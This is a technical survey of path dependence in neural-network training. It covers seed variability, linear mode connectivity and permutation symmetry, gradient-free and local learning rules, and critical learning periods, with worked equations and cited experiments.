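# Path dependence in networks trained without gradients or with local learning rules

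## What path dependence means, and the kinds of learner compared

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts them until the network does some task well. Path dependence is the sensitivity of the finished network's behaviour and internal structure to the details of training. Suppose an engineer trains a network twice on the same data, changing only the seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. She then trains it a third time and disturbs it early, for instance by adding some odd examples during only the first hundredth of the run. The three finished networks may give different answers on ordinary or unusual inputs, and even where their answers agree, they may compute them differently.

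Most of what researchers know about path dependence comes from networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes how the network's error would change with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Evolutionary methods instead try random changes and keep or average the good ones. Local learning rules, many of them modelled on the brain, adjust each connection using signals available at that connection. These methods don't use the exact gradient, and researchers don't yet know how far the findings about SGD apply to them.

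### Eight strands and a conjecture

In the LessWrong post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger use the term for how strongly a model's behaviour depends on the details of its training and the course its learning took. They divide the idea into eight aspects. They were interested in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and wanted to know whether the results of checking a partly trained model would still hold after training.

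Three of these compare one training run with another. Variance across runs is how much finished models differ when only the seed changes. Sensitivity to small changes of setup is how much they differ when, for example, two laboratories follow broadly the same recipe but differ in all the implementation details. The existence of distinct clusters is about whether models fall into a few types with nothing in between or are spread along a spectrum. In the post's invented example of clusters, one model might store the fact that apples are red in two neurons of the third layer, another might store it in an attention head (a component of language models that moves information between words) of the second layer, and no model would store it any other way.

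Four more strands concern the course of a single run. If clusters are stable, a model enters one early and stays there. The effect of a small perturbation fades, but a large enough one moves the model permanently into another cluster. The predictive power of the mid-training model is how well its state halfway through training predicts the result. Sensitivity to early interventions is how much an experimenter can change the result by intervening only in the early and middle stages. Survival of circuits is whether the groups of units that first learn part of the task still perform it at the end, or whether later, more efficient circuits have replaced them.

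The remaining strand is theoretical and concerns inductive bias, a training procedure's tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. This bias has a closed form if we can tell which of two finished solutions is likelier by inspecting them, for example by counting their connections. It has no closed form if we can only tell by working out what the network learns at each stage of training, given what it learned before.

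Hebbar and Hubinger treat these strands as one subject because they "hypothesize without proof that they are correlated", and they suspect that a general factor underlies them. They offer no evidence for such a factor, and they also raise a doubt about using a single scale from low to high path dependence. Such a scale assumes that consistency over time (the middle of a run predicts its end) trades off against consistency between runs (one run predicts another). But a procedure that builds the same circuits early in every run and never discards them would be consistent in both respects, and it would have no clear place on the scale. It therefore seems wiser to ask about each strand separately, especially for learners that nobody was considering when the conjecture was made.

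Robert Kirk, in a comment on the post, questioned whether one answer holds for all of machine learning, and thought it more likely that some training processes are highly path dependent and others are not. Hubinger agreed, and added that developers can therefore intervene through their choice of process. Kirk also noted that one clear difference between two runs is enough to establish path dependence, whereas ruling it out would require showing that two models are equivalent on basically all inputs.

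### Run-to-run variability and steerability

Two of the strands are important enough to name. Run-to-run variability is how much finished models differ when only the seed changes. Steerability is how much a deliberate change during training, especially an early one, alters the finished model. The comments on the post contain a good argument against using run-to-run variability as a measure of steerability.

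One commenter had said that the replicability of training already counts heavily against path dependence. Another replied that if all but one in 10^15 random initialisations led to the same end state, someone who reran the training with new seeds would never see anything else. Yet reaching the rare outcome on purpose would take only about 50 bits of selection (the base-2 logarithm of 10^15 is 49.8), which a simple nudge can easily supply. The second commenter gave the example of a small network that learns to separate two classes of points. With a penalty on the size of the weights for roughly the first 100 steps and none afterwards, it ended with a different dividing line from a network that never had the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 further steps. The first commenter accepted the point about nudges, but would not call it path dependence if the path makes no difference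 across the runs that the procedure actually produces. This disagreement is about terminology, and using separate terms resolves it.

The reverse is also possible in principle. If chance events late in training decide the outcome, ten seeds give ten different networks, but an early intervention makes no difference because later changes erase its effects. Hebbar and Hubinger sketch a related case, in which a component that arises late destroys both of the rival features that had seemed to mark two outcomes.

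The two properties also need different experiments. Repeated seeds measure variability, but only coarsely. If twenty runs have the same outcome, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that other outcomes occur in fewer than about 14% of runs. Testing steerability requires an intervention at more than one strength and a control, preferably on the same seeds. If clusters are stable in the sense above, a weak intervention will make the model seem impossible to steer even when a slightly stronger one would have moved it permanently.

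### Comparing two finished networks

Comparing the behaviour of two networks is fairly easy, since one can give both the same inputs and count how often their outputs differ. Comparing their weights requires some geometry. The loss measures how badly a network does its task, and the loss landscape is the loss viewed as a surface over all possible settings of the weights. Training moves the weights across this surface towards lower loss. A basin is a region from which training settles into the same family of low-loss solutions. Basins depend on the training procedure as well as the surface, because a method that makes large random jumps can leave a valley where a method that takes small downhill steps would stay.

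Two runs that end at distant points have not necessarily found different solutions, and the main reason is permutation symmetry. Write $h_{l-1}$ for the signals entering layer $l$, $W_l$ for the layer's weights, $a_l = W_l h_{l-1}$ for the summed inputs of its units and $h_l = g(a_l)$ for their outputs, where $g$ is a fixed function that acts on each unit separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the units. As Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, set out, the replacement

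$$W_l' = P\,W_l, \qquad W_{l+1}' = W_{l+1}P^{\top}$$

leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, since the next layer undoes the shuffle. They count about 10^3498 such reorderings for a plain three-layer network with 512 units per layer, against some 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Which of these equivalent settings a run arrives at depends on the seed alone.

A small network shows the trouble this causes. Suppose it computes $v_1\max(0, w_1x) + v_2\max(0, w_2x)$ and the task is to output $|x|$. Run A ends with $w = (1,-1)$ and $v = (1,1)$, and run B ends with $w = (-1,1)$ and $v = (1,1)$. Both networks compute $|x|$ exactly, but averaging their weights gives $w = (0,0)$, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

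The standard measure of this effect is the error barrier, which Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define as the highest error on the straight line between two networks minus the average error of the two ends:

$$B(W_1,W_2)=\sup_{0\le\alpha\le 1}E\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(E(W_1)+E(W_2)\big)$$

Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier is close to zero; Frankle and colleagues accept anything below 2%. In the tiny example, with squared error averaged over the inputs 1 and −1, both networks have error 0 and the midpoint between them has error 1, so the barrier is 1. Swapping B's two hidden units makes its weights the same as A's, and the barrier vanishes. If two image classifiers have error rates of 8% and 10%, and the worst point on the line between them has an error rate of 60%, the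 barrier is 51 percentage points.

Definitions of the barrier differ in what they subtract. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) subtracts, at each point on the line, the average of the two ends weighted by the point's position. If the ends have errors of 8% and 14% and the error between them rises in a straight line, the formula of Frankle and colleagues gives a barrier of 3 points and this version gives none. *BUMP* (2026) and Ainsworth and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining the barrier only for networks of roughly equal loss, so their definitions don't apply when one run came out much worse than another.

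How much training the networks share also matters. Frankle and colleagues train one network for some number of steps, copy it, and finish training the two copies with different data orders. Independent runs share no training, and for them the experimenter normally looks for a good reordering of one network's units before the comparison, by pairing units that have similar weights or respond similarly to the same data. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best match by weights is NP-hard for networks of more than two layers, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, and their algorithm finds an approximate match. A low barrier after matching is therefore good evidence that the networks are connected, but a high one may only mean that the search missed the right reordering.

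Rescaling is another symmetry besides reordering. If a unit uses the function $\max(0,\cdot)$, multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change what the network computes. If run B in the example had ended with $w = (10,-10)$ and $v = (0.1, 0.1)$, it would still output $|x|$ exactly, but the network halfway to A would output about $3|x|$, and the barrier would be 4.1. Rescaling by 100 instead of 10 would raise the barrier to about 600. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this kind of rescaling to prove that the barrier between two solutions can be arbitrarily large.

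Linear connectivity is an imperfect test of whether two networks compute the same function. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reports that researchers widely take it to mean that two solutions lie in the same basin. But a high barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function, and a low barrier concerns only the loss on the data the experimenter chose, so connected networks may still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

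Linear connectivity between SGD solutions may not extend to other learners, which is another reason for caution with them. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most SGD solutions become linearly connected once their units are suitably reordered. The conjecture has to be limited to SGD solutions, because Ainsworth and colleagues constructed low-loss solutions, of a kind that SGD does not find, that no reordering can connect. They conclude that connectivity is a property of training procedures and not of architectures, so whether evolved networks have it must be measured.

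### The learners

In SGD with backpropagation, the program draws a small batch of examples, computes the network's output error $e$ (its output minus the correct answer), and passes that error back through the layers. In the notation of Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2021), in *Align, then memorise*, slightly simplified, layer $l$ changes by

$$\Delta W_l=-\eta\,\delta_l\,h_{l-1}^{\top},\qquad \delta_l=\big(W_{l+1}^{\top}\delta_{l+1}\big)\odot g'(a_l),$$

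where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\odot$ means multiplication unit by unit, and the last layer has $\delta_L=e$. The vector $\delta_l$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the inputs of each unit in the layer, so every weight receives its exact share of the blame. Large systems nearly always add running averages of past gradients (momentum, or the optimiser Adam), which carry some recent history from step to step besides the weights themselves.

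The backward pass needs the transposed forward weights $W_{l+1}^{\top}$, and critics since the 1980s have thought it implausible that a brain could keep two sets of connections matched in this way. Feedback alignment (FA), which Lillicrap and colleagues proposed in 2016, puts a fixed random matrix $F_l$ in their place:

$$\delta_l^{\mathrm{FA}}=\big(F_l\,\delta_{l+1}\big)\odot g'(a_l)$$

Direct feedback alignment (DFA), due to Nøkland in the same year, skips the layer-by-layer relay and sends the output error straight to each layer:

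$$\delta_l^{\mathrm{DFA}}=\big(F_l\,e\big)\odot g'(a_l)$$

In a network with one hidden layer, the two are the same. The matrices $F_l$ are drawn at random before the first step and never change, so the same random draw is used in every update. SGD has no equivalent, because although its initial weights are also random, training can overwrite them.

Evolution strategies (ES) dispense with the backward pass altogether. The version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made popular keeps a single parent, a vector $\theta$ of all the weights. At each step it draws $n$ vectors $\epsilon_i$ of Gaussian noise, runs the perturbed network $\theta_t+\sigma\epsilon_i$ for each, records one total reward $F_i$ per network, and moves the parent along the reward-weighted average of the noise:

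$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the perturbation and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. For example, with a single weight and $\sigma=0.1$, the noise values +1 and −1 might give rewards of 5 and 3. The sum is then 5 − 3 = 2, and dividing it by $n\sigma=0.2$ gives 10, the slope of the reward between the two trial points. With many weights the estimate is noisy, and it approximates the slope of the average reward over nearby networks instead of the slope of the network's own reward.

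Researchers differ on whether evolution strategies (ES) count as gradient-free. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) classes ES as zeroth-order because they evaluate only the objective, never its derivative. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) classes them as gradient-based because they follow an approximate gradient. Both descriptions are correct, and the second gives a reason to expect ES to behave more like SGD than methods that don't approximate a gradient. Researchers also fine-tune language models with other zeroth-order methods, which resemble ES but use only one noise vector and two loss measurements per update.

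A genetic algorithm (GA) works by selection. Such and colleagues keep a population of $N$ networks, score them all, and make the best $T$ of them the parents of the next generation. To create each of $N-1$ offspring, the program picks one parent at random, copies it and adds noise:

$$\theta'=\theta+\sigma\epsilon$$

The remaining place goes to an unaltered copy of the best network so far. The algorithm does not average networks, and it uses the scores only to choose the top $T$. The weights of an evolved network are therefore its initial weights plus the sum of all the mutations in its line of descent. Such and colleagues use this to store a network of more than four million weights in only thousands of bytes, as a list of random seeds, one for the initial weights and one for each mutation. Two members of the final population share every term of the sum up to their last common ancestor,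 much like two copies of an SGD network that split partway through training. Many GAs also use crossover, which combines the weights of two parents, but Such and colleagues left it out for simplicity. When the parents' hidden units are in different orders, crossover has the same problem as averaging runs A and B above.

Hebbian rules need neither an error nor a reward. In the plain form a connection from unit $i$ to unit $k$ grows in proportion to the product of their activities, $x_i$ and $y_k$. Weights under this rule tend to grow without bound or decay to zero, and so Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*, build on the stabilised form known as Oja's rule:

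$$\Delta w_{ik}=\eta\,y_k\,(x_i-y_k w_{ik})$$

The subtracted term shrinks a weight whose receiving unit is very active. A rule like this is a two-factor rule because it depends only on the two ends of the connection. A three-factor rule multiplies the local term by a signal broadcast to many connections at once, a role the neuromodulator dopamine is thought to play in the brain.

Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation are also local learning schemes. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) describes predictive coding as each layer predicting the layer below it, with weights changing in response to the local prediction errors. In equilibrium propagation, the network first settles into a steady state. A weak pull on its outputs towards the right answer then makes it settle into a second one. Each weight changes according to how the joint activity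 of the two units it connects differs between the two states.

A method called "local" may still use gradients. Hua and colleagues use the sign of the backpropagated gradient as their third factor, and the predictive-coding network in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* has a separate output layer trained with Adam. If such a hybrid varies between runs in the same way as SGD, its use of gradients may be the reason.

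Changing the seed also changes different things in different learners. In the experiments of Frankle and colleagues, only the data order and the random alterations of the training images differ between copies. A new seed may also change the feedback matrices in FA, or the noise drawn at every step in ES. Anyone comparing variability between learners has to state which of the random ingredients in the table they changed and which they held fixed.

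| Learner | What is random | What carries over from step to step | What information the update uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with backpropagation | initial weights, order of the data, random alterations of the examples | weights, plus running averages of gradients if the optimiser keeps them | exact derivative of the batch loss for every weight |
| FA | as for SGD, plus the feedback matrices | weights and the unchanging feedback matrices | output error, relayed layer by layer through the random matrices |
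| DFA | as for FA | as for FA | output error, sent directly to each layer |
| ES | initial weights, noise vectors at every step, chance events in the environment | one parent | one score for each perturbed copy |
| GA without crossover | initial population, choice of parents, mutations, chance events in the environment | the selected parents and the best network | which networks rank in the top group |
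| Hebbian rule (two-factor) | initial weights, order of the data | weights | activity at the two ends of each connection |
| Predictive coding | initial weights, order of the data | weights | prediction errors between neighbouring layers |
| Equilibrium propagation | initial weights, order of the data | weights | difference in local activity between two settled states |

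## Evidence from backpropagation: repeated runs, linear connectivity and early training

The experiments in this section all train networks with exact gradients, using SGD or Adam. They measure how far copies of a network diverge when only the seed changes, at what point in training a network settles into one basin, and whether poor data at the start permanently harms the network. The learners described above share only some features of SGD, so a result should apply to them only if whatever causes it is also present in them.

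### Copies that match on the test set and differ elsewhere

Two networks can have the same test score and give quite different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured this with BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of a small output layer and the order of the examples. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

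On new sentence pairs from the same collection, MNLI, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words, for example that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap the subject and object like this, where guessing would score 50%, the copies scored between 0% and 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

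The copies' accuracy was reasonably consistent on five of the six main groups of pairs in HANS. Even within the variable group, the copies all made the same mistake on pairs that depend on the passive voice, where none scored above 4%. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the loss landscape has many minima that are equally attractive to the network, and that small random differences in training determine which one a run reaches. An unfamiliar test therefore reveals differences between runs only where the training data and the network's inductive bias don't determine the answer, so agreement among several evolved networks on one such test would be weak evidence against path dependence.

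The difference between the BERT copies is also visible in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a result of Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the same 100 copies by whether low-loss paths connect them. Sorting the copies by their success on the variable HANS pairs gives essentially the same groups. Copies that used sentence structure lay in one basin, and a barrier separated them from copies that relied on overlapping words, although the ordinary test set did not distinguish them.

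### How much the test score itself varies

Test scores also differ between seeds, but part of that spread arises because two equally good networks will get different scores by chance on a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. With the test-set effect removed, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08 points, so the finite test set caused nearly all of the smaller model's variation but little of the larger model's. Comparisons between the spread of evolved networks and the spread of SGD networks need the same correction.

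In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, so their runs, unlike fine-tuned copies, shared no training history. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The seed set both the initial weights and the way the training text was split into batches. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds, with two exceptions among the fifty runs. The internal representations of grammar and meaning also developed along similar curves.

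Individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of the first seed using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. If a question has four options and models choose each equally often, $p_e$ is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means two models pick the same option 62.5% of the time. Kappa for McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies on MNLI would be about 0.9, assuming the three labels are equally common. The BERT copies' shared pretraining is one likely reason for the gap. Another is that the small language models tested on science questions often answer wrongly, and two models can both be wrong but choose different options.

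The two exceptional runs, both at the largest size, had sudden spikes in their loss and finished with lower accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each saved checkpoint's weights with a few statistics and fitted a model that assigns the checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, but the exceptional runs entered one state too early, skipped the next and later fell back, and these deviations began long before their test scores dropped. Yet the method predicted a run's final accuracy reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the state of these models at mid-training was a poor predictor of their final accuracy. It is still unknown whether much larger models have more such runs, because cost limited the study to 410 million parameters.

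### A change to one weight

Changing the random seed usually changes several things at once. To isolate a single disturbance, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to some point, copied it, and added a small perturbation to the copy's weights. They then trained both networks on the same batches in the same order, so that minibatch noise (the randomness in which examples each step uses) could not make them diverge. At the end of training, they measured the training-loss barrier between the two.

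Most of these experiments trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images. At the start of training, a perturbation about 0.01% the size of the initial weights produced a large barrier, and changing only one weight was enough. The same perturbation had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, only perturbations about 10% the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. Runs can therefore diverge without minibatch noise, because training itself amplifies tiny differences. Although the name "butterfly effect" implies exponential growth, as in chaotic weather models, Kwok and colleagues found none in either the barrier or the distance between the weights.

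Larger batches and a longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate gradually rises) made training more stable, while Adam and a penalty on large weights made it less stable. A wide, shallow network was the most stable, but even with a longer warm-up, it diverged when Kwok and colleagues perturbed it at the start of training.

To check whether the barrier came only from a different order of hidden units, Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one copy to match the other, and the barrier did not shrink. Copies with larger barriers also had less similar internal activity, and they conclude that the copies probably compute different functions. The reordering test does not settle the question, because Ainsworth and colleagues also could not connect independently trained ResNet-20 networks of ordinary width, and a better search for matching units might succeed in both cases. Kwok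 and colleagues reply that matching usually lowers a barrier at least somewhat, and here it did not.

### When a network settles into a basin

Frankle and colleagues published the experiment behind much of this work in 2020. Its purpose was to find the point after which minibatch noise no longer affects which basin a network reaches. It has four steps:

1. Train a network with random initial weights for $k$ steps.
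2. Make two copies, and train both to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images.
3. Measure the error of 30 networks evenly spaced along the straight line between the two finished copies.
4. Compute the barrier, and repeat the whole procedure for other values of $k$.

For each $k$ they averaged nine results, from three initialisations with three runs each. When they split the copies at the very start, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. For larger $k$ the barrier shrank, and it fell below their 2% threshold early in training:

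| Network | Data | Copies connected from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | the start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 of 63,000 (1.5%) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 of 63,000 (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (a large photograph collection) | epoch 28 (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The table uses error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split point that Frankle and colleagues tried. The percentages for the larger networks therefore depend on whether error is measured on test or training images.

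The barrier might fall with later splits only because the copies have less time to move apart. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by training the copies for a full-length run after the split, with the learning-rate schedule restarted. The barriers were indistinguishable from those measured without the extra training. The early steps must therefore have changed the network's position in the landscape in a way that the later noise could not undo.

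They also found that the end of this unstable phase matters for how well a network can learn. When Frankle and colleagues deleted most of the weights in a trained ResNet-50, reset the rest to their initial values and trained the sparse network again, it finished 2.4 points less accurate than the full network. When they instead reset the remaining weights to their values from a little way into training, the sparse networks reached full accuracy. In general, the sparsest networks reached full accuracy only when two copies trained with different noise ended up linearly connected.

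The experiment measures how much runs vary after a shared start, but it doesn't test whether they can be steered. After 3% of training, data order no longer determines which basin ResNet-20 reaches, but a deliberate disturbance might. Kwok and colleagues found that large enough perturbations still made networks diverge when ordinary noise no longer could.

### Connecting runs that share no training

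Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways of reordering one network's units to match those of another trained from different initial weights, an approach they call Git Re-Basin. The first matches units by their responses to data. The second matches them by their weights, finding the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed and cycling through the layers until nothing changes. The third learns the reordering by training and is much slower.

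After matching, Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier between two networks trained on MNIST. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a barrier remained at the ordinary width, but it shrank as they widened the layers and eventually vanished. On ImageNet, the best reordering removed only 67% of the barrier. They think wider networks would do better there too, but they did not show this.

They also looked for connectivity between networks at earlier stages of training. They could not find it near the start, but it appeared gradually as training went on. However, they mention that Benzing and colleagues had connected networks at initialisation with a reordering computed at the end of training. The search may therefore have missed connectivity that existed near the start, because it has less structure to match when the weights are still nearly random.

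A set of networks can be hard to merge even when the barrier between each pair is low. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) identifies a flaw in the Git Re-Basin procedure for merging more than two networks. The procedure matches each network to the average of the others, but before matching, that average may lie outside any basin. The paper proposes merging the networks two at a time instead. This matters for evolved populations because researchers may also want to average their members.

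### Basins held in place by noise

Independently trained networks are often connected by a curved path of low loss, even when the straight line between them crosses a high barrier. In principle a network could drift along such a path from one solution to the other, but in practice SGD stays near one end. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, attribute this to minibatch noise combined with changes in the width of the low-loss valley along the path.

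Their toy model is a particle in a valley with the loss $V(x,y)=\tfrac12 g(y)x^2$. The floor of the valley runs along $y$ at zero loss, and $g(y)$ sets how sharply the sides curve at each point. Random noise of strength $T$ jostles the particle. If it moves quickly from side to side and slowly along the valley, its average squared distance from the floor is $T/g(y)$. The average drift along the valley is then

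$$\dot y=-\tfrac12\,g'(y)\,\langle x^2\rangle=-\frac{T}{2}\,\frac{g'(y)}{g(y)}$$

which points towards the wider parts, even though the floor is perfectly level. (Di Carlo and colleagues give the formula without the factor of one half, which alters the strength of the drift but not its direction.) Over a long time the particle's chance of being near $y$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{g(y)}$. If the sides curve four times as sharply in the middle of the valley as at the ends, the particle is half as likely to be there. With 20 such side directions instead of one, it is about a million times less likely.

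Di Carlo and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found low-loss paths between them. The curvature of the loss rose sharply in the middle of every path. They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them with a version of SGD that returned the weights to the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted towards the nearer end, in one case even though the loss rose slightly on the way. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, both of which make SGD noisier, and stronger still with Adam or momentum.

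They also repeated the copying experiment of Frankle and colleagues. As the split point moved later, the loss barrier between the copies disappeared first, while a bump in curvature lasted longer. Two copies can therefore meet the test for linear connectivity while the noise still keeps them apart. The evidence comes from image classifiers of modest size, and the researchers note that their path-finding methods may favour certain kinds of path. Their toy model still makes a useful distinction, because it needs noise in the weights but that noise does not have to come from minibatches.

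### Damage from a poor start

Besides influencing which solution a network reaches, early data can do lasting harm to its performance. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and blurred the images for the first part of the run, by shrinking each one to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. They then trained it on sharp images for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher than normal, up to three times as high. They chose blur because it resembles a cataract, which can permanently weaken an animal's sight if it is present early in life.

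To find the most sensitive period, Achille and colleagues applied the blur for 40 epochs at different times. It did most harm when it began at about epoch 30, while accuracy would normally be rising fast, and little or no harm late in training. Networks recovered fully from training on upside-down images or with swapped class labels. Replacing every image with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blurring did. They suggest that this is because noise contains no information about real images, whereas blurred images lead the network to learn, wrongly, that pictures have no fine detail.

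They ruled out several explanations. The effect appeared in a network without the convolutional layers typical of image classifiers, and in one with shortcut connections that help gradients reach the early layers. It also appeared with Adam and with a constant learning rate, so a falling learning rate is not the cause. Adding layers made it stronger.

Achille and colleagues looked for the cause in the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights $w$ affect the probabilities $p_w(y|x)$ that the network assigns to each label $y$ for an image $x$. They summarised it in one number:

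$$\mathrm{tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\big[\lVert\nabla_w\log p_w(y|x)\rVert^2\big]$$

In normal training this number rose steeply and then fell as accuracy levelled off, and the network's sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. Without blur, the middle layers carried most of the information. With blur until epoch 100, the top layers carried more, and the middle layers never caught up after the images became sharp. The paper shows a correlation, but not that the rise and fall causes the sensitive period. The results do suggest that the distribution of information across layers is set early in training.

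### A critical period in a network simple enough to solve

Two of the same researchers later found a model in which the mechanism can be calculated. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, removed the nonlinear function between layers. The network can then only multiply its input by a single matrix, but it still learns nonlinearly because its layers are multiplied together. It has two parallel pathways, A and B, whose outputs are added. The pathways represent an animal's two eyes, and temporarily blocking one corresponds to covering an eye.

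Suppose that the data contain a feature of strength $S$, and let $K_a$ and $K_b$ be the amounts of it that the two pathways supply. If each pathway has $D$ layers and all its layers start out equally strong, a balance that training preserves, their equations reduce to

$$\tau\frac{dK_a}{dt}=D\,K_a^{\,2-2/D}\,\big(S-K_a-K_b\big)$$

and likewise for B. The constant $\tau$ only sets the speed. The last bracket is the part of the feature that neither pathway yet supplies, and learning stops when it reaches zero. The middle term makes a pathway learn faster the more of the feature it already has, and with more layers the advantage grows.

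The effect of a head start depends strongly on depth. Suppose $S=10$, both pathways start at 0.01, and B is blocked until A reaches 0.1. With one layer per pathway, the head start hardly matters, and B ends up supplying almost half of the feature. With two layers, the 10 to 1 ratio persists, and B supplies 9%. With four layers, B supplies about 0.2%, because by the time it is unblocked, A is learning so much faster that it leaves B almost nothing to learn.

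Kleinman and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an actual linear network with four layers per pathway using SGD. Blocking B for the first 150 epochs left every feature in A. Blocking it midway affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and blocking it from epoch 750 to 900 changed almost nothing. Networks with ordinary nonlinear units behaved similarly. When they blocked B early and also permanently disabled one feature in A, B then learned only that feature.

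In this model, blocking B causes a lasting internal change but leaves the complete network's output the same, because the two pathways together still supply the whole feature. The damage would show only if B later had to be used alone. In the blur experiment, by contrast, the network's accuracy suffered. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) makes a related distinction, attributing the linear result to a manufactured defect in one half of the network for which the other half compensates. Elsewhere in their paper, Kleinman and colleagues report a result closer to the blur case, in which early training on one task could harm performance on a later one, and the harm was greater in deeper networks.

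Competition between inputs also appears in less simplified networks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes image classifiers with two simulated sensors, one of which initially received blurred input. The longer the blur lasted, the worse the final accuracy, and the blur did more permanent damage to deeper networks.

### What pretraining leaves behind

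Fine-tuning raises the same question at a larger scale, since pretraining is a very long early phase. If early training fixed the basin, fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model would always end in the same basin. This is roughly what happens for image classifiers. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining made their image networks more stable during fine-tuning, and that transfer from a 100-class version of CIFAR to the 10-class version was more stable than the reverse.

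This pattern did not hold for language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the language tasks, the 2-million-step checkpoint gave the largest barriers between perturbed and unperturbed copies. They found a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo, a larger open language model, on school mathematics problems. They suspect that a model can fit its pretraining text too closely and become brittle, but they did not test this.

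For all the BERT and OLMo checkpoints, perturbations earlier in fine-tuning led to larger barriers. Fine-tuning therefore has a sensitive early phase, however long the pretraining was. The 100 BERT copies of McCoy and colleagues fit this pattern, since they started from the same pretrained weights but ended in at least two basins with different behaviour. Pretraining narrows the range of outcomes, but fine-tuning can still affect which of the remaining ones a network reaches.

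### Which ingredients the findings need

The experiments removed or varied different things, which gives some evidence about what each finding depends on. But they all used exact gradients, so they don't show whether any finding depends on exact gradients.

| Finding | Landscape and data | Minibatch noise | Exact gradients | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies differ on unfamiliar inputs | several solutions must fit the training data about equally well | probably not needed, since runs diverge without it | unknown | untested for behaviour |
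| Copies become connected after a shared start | needed, and width helps when runs share no start | separates copies early and helps to confine them later | unknown | a wide, shallow network was more stable |
| An early deficit does lasting harm | depends on which features the deficit removes | not needed in the linear model | unknown | needed, and the harm grows with it |

The first row should be the easiest to reproduce with another learning method. If the training data leave a question open, any method without a strong bias toward one answer may settle it by chance. A method with a stronger bias would produce copies that agree more often, but they could all be consistently wrong, as the BERT copies were on the passive voice.

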